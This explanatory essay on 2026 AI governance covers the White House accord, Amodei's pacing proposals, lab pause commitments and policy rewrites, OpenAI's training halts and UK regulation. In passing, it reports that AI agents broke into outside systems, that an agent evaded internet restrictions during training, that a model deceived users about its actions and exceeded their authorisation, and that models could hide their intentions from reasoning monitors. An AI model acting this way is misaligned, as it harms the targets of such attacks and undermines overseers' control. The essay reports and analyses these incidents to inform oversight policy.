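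An antitrust waiver had little support in Washington. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies feared it would strengthen the largest firms. A law requiring every frontier company to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies obeying the same law are not making an agreement with each other.

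### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name his administration had begun to use for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company promised four layers of controls, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*:

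- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment
- an internal team to make sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The companies also promised that their models would not break into computer systems in unintended ways, according to text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The signatories added that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

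Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. It contains no penalties or means of enforcement, and when the companies signed it, nobody had settled who would choose the auditors or what standards they would apply. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Trump unserious about the risks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began attacking outside systems. Independent auditors are meant to catch that kind of failure, but this works only if someone outside the company's management acts on their reports.

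Sacks presented the accord as companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan, which required nothing from the government. But an auditor who occasionally checks a company's controls sees less than an evaluator who works beside its engineers, and the signatories made no promise about how fast they would build stronger models.

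The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Until they set those standards, an auditor may have no common standard to check them against.

### A ban or a speed limit

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than the companies. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. It has not become law.

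Regulators can enforce a ban of this kind in time only if its limit is set below superintelligence, and the same is true of the prohibition the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025. A lower limit would leave more room for error, but it would also stop more systems that are useful, and companies would resist it harder.

On 30 November Amodei outlined his own proposal for legislation. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies could build it safely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks before releasing a model and whenever they began to train a new one or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and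 regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on automated AI development. A company that built a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build its next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Under the fifth principle, an agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei preferred this to a cap on compute but suggested no values for the thresholds.

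The waiting period would delay each new model by less than the full 60 or 90 days, because engineers could keep working with the old one. If building the next model takes six months with the old system's help and four with the new one's, engineers would finish half the work during a three-month wait and the other half in two months with the new system. The job would take five months instead of four, a delay of one month. If the new system could do the whole job in 0.6 months, the same wait would stretch it to 3.3 months, a delay of 2.7. In general, the delay equals the wait multiplied by the share of development time that the new system saves.

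The rule therefore causes little delay while AI gives modest help, and the delay approaches its full length as AI takes over the work. This suits the danger Amodei had in mind. The delay depends on inspectors being able to tell which system did which work, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe much of their work as safety research.

Amodei's proposals had changed considerably since June:

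| | June 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | Release of models that fail outside tests | The rate at which companies improve their models | Release, training and internal use; use of much stronger models to build successors |
| Who would decide | Government, after outside assessment | Companies together, with government help; later, governments together | Regulators and a qualified agency |
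| Legal basis | A new law | Voluntary at first, then agreements that may need a waiver | A new law |

The November plan would give a government power over AI training itself, which the EU's AI Act does not do. By then, the government he was asking had already rejected much weaker measures.

Critics on the other side thought Amodei's call was still too weak. Casar answered that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that the country had to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with most of the proposals but doubted that audits would be effective, noting that labs had not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country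 joined. The question is fair because the fear of authoritarian states would no longer apply, leaving only Amodei's other two reasons against a pause.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It was the first delay that any of the September signatories had announced with a call to slow down. Lotz (2026) reported it in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

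### The charge of regulatory capture

Il Foglio made Sacks's accusation in more detail. It argued that companies generally want rules that suit them rather than fewer rules. It said Anthropic had adopted embedded evaluators and then asked governments to impose them on its competitors, a standard way of raising rivals' costs. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule for profit and people who support it on principle, after the smugglers and preachers who both supported bans on selling alcohol. Il Foglio wrote that one man was playing both parts in this case.

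The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* added that rules would burden newcomers with little money the most, and questioned the independence of the evaluators. METR claims to take no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine also reported that Anthropic would pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Paying one's own inspector creates a conflict of interest, as auditors in other industries know well. The obvious remedy is for a public agency to choose the evaluators and pay them through a levy on the companies.

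In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, and thought regulation could change this. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly under the leadership of a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

Amodei answered several of these points in November. His proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, so small start-ups would face none of the new costs. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their negligence. Firms that write rules for their own benefit usually want a single national standard and protection from lawsuits, and he gave up both. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which was Karpf's complaint.

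Even with these concessions, a slowdown at the frontier would protect the companies that were ahead when it began, which in late 2026 included Anthropic. A newcomer that caught up would have to meet the same requirements with less money. But a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be a good rule, as when a careful manufacturer asks for a safety standard it already meets. The risk of capture is greatest in the antitrust waiver, which would let the largest companies agree on limits among themselves. Because the administration also rejected a law, the companies could slow down together only by private agreement, despite its legal risks.

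## What AI companies promised about stopping, and the pauses they made

A company can stop its own work without a new law or an antitrust waiver. From 2023, the leading labs wrote policies describing when they would stop. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice halted some of its training and Anthropic delayed the start of a training run, but by then both had loosened their original promises.

### How a conditional commitment works

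A conditional commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explained in 2024 that under such a commitment, a company must have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and will delay development or release if it needs time to prepare them. Commenters quoted this definition while debating his 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

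Such a commitment needs a threshold, a test, a set of safeguards and a halt, and Anthropic's rule on biological and chemical weapons has all four. Its threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests for this by examining what its models know about biology, and has supported a long laboratory trial. A model over the threshold needs protections that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, checks on the users who get exemptions, and security against theft of the model's weights. Until 2026, Anthropic's policy implied a halt if the protections were not ready.

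Testing turned out to be the weak part of the policy. When Anthropic revised it in February 2026, the company explained that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low (Anthropic, 2026). But passing a knowledge test does not show that somebody could build a weapon with a model's help, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025 as a precaution, and it did not have to stop because they were ready.

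This was a good outcome, and Anthropic described the cost as reasonable. An unclear test matters more when the missing safeguard would be expensive or take years to build, because a company then has a strong reason to decide its model is still below the threshold.

### From the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023, four months after the pause letter, the White House announced the first set of promises, which were voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They did not promise to halt development or say what they would do if a test went badly. Anthropic addressed this two months later in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and other labs followed.

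| Date | Document | When the company would stop |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | No promise to stop |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | If training more powerful models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first version | No release of a model above "medium" risk after safeguards, and no further development above "high" |
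| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | It might put release or development on hold if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | No development or release of a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework | "High" capability requires safeguards before release; "Critical" capability requires them during development too |
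| February 2026 | Anthropic's rewritten policy | A promise to delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors have strong safeguards |

The Seoul commitments come closest to what the Future of Life Institute had wanted. Sixteen companies made them at the summit after Britain's at Bletchley Park, and they cover development as well as release. One signatory, Zhipu AI, is a Chinese developer, which slightly weakens the objection that China would never join. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no outsider decides whether a model has crossed them.

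Over time the labs also added exceptions to their commitments in case competitors took fewer precautions. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the exception in Anthropic's 2023 policy applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to acknowledge any such change publicly.

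### Did Anthropic drop the promise to stop alone?

Anthropic changed its commitment to pause training in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. In the original policy, Anthropic had written that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its scaling outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the strictest safeguards to the second list and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

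Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. In its announcement, Anthropic added that US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and that the company could not build some protections alone. The research organisation RAND had described security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" in a study.

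Anthropic's argument repeats Sundar Pichai's question of March 2023, about what it means to stop if others don't, though the company had become known for answering it differently. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which Anthropic is not well placed to judge impartially.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Long before the rewrite, a critic commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* argued that the policy had never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic had misled people about this. Williams and Freund thought the exit already in the policy had always made the promise conditional, but that Anthropic had failed to correct readers who took it as binding. Karnofsky called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new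 version. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite negatively at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exit, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third, partly because the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. They worried most that a report in which the company calls the risks too high while defending a release would not get the same reaction as a pause, which would have been a credible alarm.

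In April, after readers asked for clarity, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought pausing was appropriate. This did not restore the earlier promise, because every lab already had that freedom in 2023.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both concerning models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

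The second condition is hard to meet because it fails if even one competitor is careless. If five rivals each had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only about a third of the time.

### The threshold for AI that builds AI

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI development includes a published number, but applying it still takes a lot of judgement. One of the two ways to cross the threshold is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those people cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $4 billion would count.

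The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic measures by results. If developers use three times as much compute in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined effect is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The doubling must be relative to the fastest sustained pace seen without significant help from AI, and it must be plausible that automation caused much of it. The trend must also look likely to accelerate further.

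In July Anthropic decided that its threshold is not crossed when AI tools only restore progress to its earlier pace. Suppose that progress would have slowed from a ninefold to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, since two years of threefold gains equal one ninefold year, but the overall pace is no higher than before. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is sensible if the only danger is runaway progress, but it is less reassuring about the danger that people lose track of how their systems work when AI does most of the building, which can happen at a constant pace.

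The company has changed this threshold several times. Until February 2026 it had a lower one, for a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks of misaligned models. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy dropped the lower threshold. Anthropic had meanwhile begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for one to cross the threshold, so it still did the work that crossing would have required. Even so, this is the clearest example of a company removing a threshold as its models approached it.

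By November 2026 the remaining threshold may also have been close. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The threshold differs from this estimate because it concerns overall capabilities and uses a baseline without AI help.

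Crossing the threshold would not trigger a halt. Anthropic would be accountable to the public for progress on a list of goals, including research into much stronger security, complete records of its AI development, and risk reports that outsiders review. It recommends that developers at this level make a strong argument that their models are safe, but promises to do so itself only if one of the two conditions about competitors applies.

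Anthropic also assesses its own progress on the goals. In October, it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had met one of them almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters and comparing it with the outsiders it pays to do the same.

### OpenAI's halt in August

OpenAI's framework did lead to a halt. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a model with Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new paths to severe harm, and cybersecurity is among the areas the company tracks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier.

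On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI had also stopped some research immediately after the Hugging Face incident and restarted it case by case. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no end date, and so was much of the work on Astra.

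Work could resume once it met stricter rules on isolating models from the internet and other systems. For the largest run, OpenAI also wanted evidence from smaller runs that the model behaved as intended. For models above a certain capability, it extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious, and staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used by the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that customers would not pay for it.

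The monitors work partly by reading what a model writes while it reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that this writing does not always reflect the model's motives accurately, according to research by Anthropic and others. OpenAI said it had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that writing.

This conditional commitment worked much as its supporters had hoped. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence and stopped training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the framework, because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The changes OpenAI announced made the framework stricter. But GPT-6 Astra was on sale within about five weeks of the warning, and OpenAI alone had decided that its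 safeguards were good enough.

### The second halt, in September

On 20 September an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It was trying to complete a search task and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case, the argument and evidence that the run was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet.

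OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to run more tests in which people or models deliberately try to break the restrictions before resuming. It resumed on 1 October, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, so the full halt lasted eleven days at most. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved.

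Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the further tests found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that gave models a limited connection. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without live internet access until it has adequate safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that each model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

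The trigger this time was a failed safeguard, not a new capability. A failed safeguard is easier to recognise, because a model either reached the internet or did not, while experts can argue for months about whether a model is dangerous.

Shortly afterwards, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI said the September halt did not cover this model, and the company planned to train later models from the same base. Sam Altman described the cancellation as a normal decision about a product that would not have been good for users.

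In 2023 Max Tegmark said that no company could pause alone. OpenAI later did so twice in two months, while Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down. OpenAI's pauses covered only a few weeks, and the leading American labs are usually a few months apart. The pauses show that a lab can stop briefly to repair its safeguards, but they are much weaker evidence that one would stop for six months.

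### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and alignment methods, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

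Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that, besides this delay, Anthropic had held back the general release of some new models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next, a milder version of the speed limit that Amodei wants in law.

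Amodei presented the delay as a choice, not as a result of the formal conditions for delay that Anthropic had kept in its policy. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This is also a conditional promise, but he stated no threshold or test for it.

The newsletter techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin, and that the company alone would decide when it was ready. Its second objection was that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month and had released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Johnson reported that embedded evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Accenture now had access like an employee's. This weakens the first objection,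 because they could in principle confirm when training starts. The second objection stands, because the delay withheld little that customers could have bought that month.

The company's shares rose about 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, but some funds had to buy them because a stock index was adding the company at that day's close. The rise is therefore poor evidence that markets reward caution, though it does suggest that the six-week delay did not worry shareholders.

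### The objections of 2023

Conditional commitments address several objections to the pause letter. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng thought it was too early to stop, but a conditional commitment places little burden on a company until a danger appears. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail, whereas these policies specify particular capabilities and protections. A lab that reaches a threshold knows what it must build before it continues, which gives the pause a purpose that Amodei thought one in 2023 would have lacked.

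These promises do not resolve the objection about rivals. In the two-lab example, a lab whose rival continues scores 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. Breaking a public promise damages the lab's reputation, and if that damage exceeds 1, the lab will keep its word. But a lab that rewrites its promise beforehand and explains why probably suffers less damage than one that breaks it when it is due to pause. Anthropic rewrote its promise before it reached the levels at which keeping it would have set the company back most.

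Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had defended frequent revision well before then. He compared early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults, because waiting for a mature science of AI risk could take decades. He asked critics to look less at rigour and more at whether companies keep revising their frameworks and resolve the questions they leave open. This is a fair defence of changes that fix bad tests, but it does not cover changes that companies justify by saying competitors will not do the same, because those changes reflect what companies learned about the market, not about the risk.

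OpenAI's revisions after August 2026 made its promises stricter, following an embarrassing public failure. Anthropic's February 2026 revisions weakened its promises about future safeguards but kept the safeguards it had already built. Competition seems to have put less pressure on existing safeguards than on planned ones.

### Judging one's own threshold

Anthropic replaced its promise to stop with risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months and sometimes submits to outside review. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It then published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report.

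The August report runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. It noted that the existing evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating, so choosing the higher one was a matter of judgment.

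METR agreed with Anthropic's rating and did not accuse the company of hiding a crossed threshold. Its findings are still troubling. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, and the company may not be able to tell when. A company can then cross a danger threshold without being dishonest, by interpreting unclear evidence in its own favor when stopping would mean losing its lead.

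METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, announced on 23 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, UA.News reported. OpenAI, not the outside testers, decided when to halt its training and when to resume.

Anthropic wrote in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. thezvi reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027. It could set thresholds that no single lab can rewrite, provided the labs do not control it.

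## UK policy after the white paper, 2023 to 2026

British ministers relied heavily on AI companies' promises about their own models. In the white paper of March 2023, the government put off legislation until it knew more, and neither the Conservatives who wrote it nor the Labour government that followed passed a law on the most powerful models. Instead they built up a public body that tests such models with the companies' consent. After AI agents broke into real computer systems in the summer of 2026, a growing number of MPs and peers concluded that it was not enough to rely on that consent.

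### Sunak and the labs

On 24 May 2023, eight weeks after the white paper, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and the voluntary steps the labs were considering. The white paper had discussed existential risk in a box about unlikely threats. Six days after the meeting, all three company heads signed the statement on extinction risk from AI.

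The joint statement after the meeting contains no request for a pause. Sunak defended the white paper as a deliberately agile response, and the company heads agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. In March Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had described the taskforce as a way to strengthen British capability. By May the government also wanted it to develop approaches to AI safety.

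The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government launched around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed a declaration there on sharing responsibility for the risks of frontier AI and cooperating on research. No participant promised to slow AI development, but the leading developers agreed to let governments test their most powerful models.

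When the white paper came out in March 2023, no regulator clearly had authority over companies that trained foundation models. By the end of the year, officials could examine such models at the companies' invitation, which the companies could withdraw. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published in May, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some models before release. They wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused and to publish its reasons for refusing.

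### The case for waiting

The UK government replied to the consultation on its white paper in February 2024, more than ten months after publishing it, though it had planned to do so within six. It kept the five principles without giving them legal force. In 2023 it had thought specific action on foundation models "premature", but it now made a case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few organisations that build highly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced existing ones. It accepted that these models posed a particular challenge to its context-based scheme, and that every country would eventually have to legislate "once understanding of risk has matured".

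Ministers had several reasons for not legislating at once. They thought a law written before they understood the risks and remedies would deprive the country of some of AI's benefits and leave it unable to adapt quickly to new risks. Principles without legal force were easier to change while officials were still building the scheme. The voluntary approach also seemed to be working, since the labs had agreed at Bletchley to testing. Donelan added that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the British approach, but this is weak evidence in its favour because companies rarely object to voluntary rules.

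The argument that governments knew too little about AI to legislate has held up fairly well for detailed rules about how to build a model. Dario Amodei, who by 2026 wanted strict legislation, still thought that a law from 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. The EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late.

The argument for waiting until the risks were better understood is much less convincing for rules that would only have required companies to give the government information. Ministers needed to understand the risks before they could say what a safe model looked like, but not before requiring developers to report large training runs, disclose accidents or hand over models for testing. The white paper itself had floated requiring reports of large training runs. Ministers would have learned something from any of these measures,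 so if ignorance was the problem, it was a reason to pass such laws quickly.

Ministers also set no test for when understanding would be mature enough to legislate. They said they would do so "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". The companies' conditional commitments, despite their exceptions, did name particular capabilities that would require a response.

Some of the pressure in Parliament at that point was in the opposite direction. In *UK will miss AI goldrush unless Government adopts a more positive vision*, published in February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It considered fears for human existence exaggerated, and warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as a few firms raced to dominate the market. Yet it also called for mandatory safety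 tests for high-risk models, which was more compulsion than ministers were seeking.

### What regulators received

Until such a law was in place, Britain relied on its existing regulators. In the white paper, the government had left open whether to give them a statutory duty to have due regard to the principles, and had promised them no specific sum and no new powers.

The government put off the duty again in 2024. It wrote to 13 regulators, including the Bank of England, the medicines regulator and Ofsted, which inspects schools, and asked them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April. It made the same request to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department. Ministers would decide on the duty after reading the plans. Labour won the general election that July, and the duty never became law.

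The government announced £10 million to help regulators develop skills and tools for AI. Split equally among the 14 bodies it had asked for plans, that would be about £700,000 each, though ministers wanted regulators to share costs by developing tools jointly. The taskforce had started with £100 million, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in 2023 for funding on the scale of aviation or medicines safety. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient" compared with even the UK revenues of the leading developers.

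Ministers promised to review gaps in regulators' powers, but two and a half years later the gaps were still wide. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, that the law was "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. The committee thought large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models, though those businesses were often less able to prevent harm. Some respondents to the government's 2022 policy paper had made nearly the same complaint. The committee also found that regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block a release that poses an unacceptable risk, according to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

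The human rights committee wanted a dedicated AI bill and a single independent oversight body with power to impose sanctions, which meant abandoning the 2023 approach of working through existing regulators. The government had rejected a new regulator in 2023 because it feared one would cause confusion, but the committee found considerable confusion without one. In May 2024 a Commons committee with a different remit had supported working through existing regulators, provided ministers stood ready to legislate.

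### Labour's promise

Labour campaigned in the 2024 election on a promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which addressed the gap in the white paper. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, included a similar commitment. Over two years later, Rough (2026) noted in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, that the government had introduced no such legislation.

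The delay was awkward for companies as well as campaigners. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one speaker complained that ministers had stalled and that the parliamentary session was nearly over with no bill (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Companies were supposed to prepare for possibly heavy rules without knowing what they would be. Businesses had told the previous government that uncertainty about regulation could slow their use of AI, and an unfulfilled promise to regulate probably adds to that uncertainty.

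Ministers seem to have delayed a bill partly because they cared more about other things. The human rights committee thought the government had focused on growth, although it credited ministers with important steps on some risks, especially to national security. In a Lords debate in June 2026 (also on Parallel Parliament), Baroness Lloyd of Effra began the government's reply with scientific innovation, public sector reform and productivity before turning to security and control. In 2025 the government had renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's success may also have contributed to the delay, because companies were letting it test their models and a minister could easily feel that a bill would put this goodwill at risk.

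Parliament passed one relevant law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which gives ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. Rough wrote in October that ministers had not used this power. The Act lets them move quickly against one kind of harm, but it was not the law on powerful models that Labour had promised.

### The argument over a kill switch

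OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the British government responded by announcing an "agentic AI incident response capability", which Computer Weekly compared to first responders for cyberattacks. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

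Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to create what he called "a necessary emergency kill switch". Arab48's *بريطانيا ترفض مقترح "زرّ إيقاف" للذكاء الاصطناعي في حالات الطوارئ* (2026) reports that he and other peers raised the idea in the Lords on 1 September. They warned that security agencies and regulators had no flexible legal mechanism to force the physical or digital shutdown of an advanced autonomous model that was behaving uncontrollably, failing in self-reinforcing ways, or acting seriously at odds with its intended goals.

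On 11 September 2026 the Cabinet Office rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". A spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. According to the statement, quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), companies are responsible for making their products safe. Officials added that the government was considering whether it needed further targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

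This is a sound answer to somebody who wants Britain to pause AI alone, and it is close to Sundar Pichai's point in 2023 about what stopping means if others carry on. But Clement-Jones was asking for something narrower, a power to deal with an emergency. If a criminal group rented computers in a data centre near London and used them to run a downloaded model that attacked hospitals, an order to switch off those computers would stop that part of the attack, whatever anyone was developing in California or China. If the model ran on servers in America, a British order could block British users from reaching the company's service, but the attacks on British hospitals could continue. The value of the power depends on where the dangerous model is running, and most of the data centres that run the most advanced models are in the United States or elsewhere abroad.

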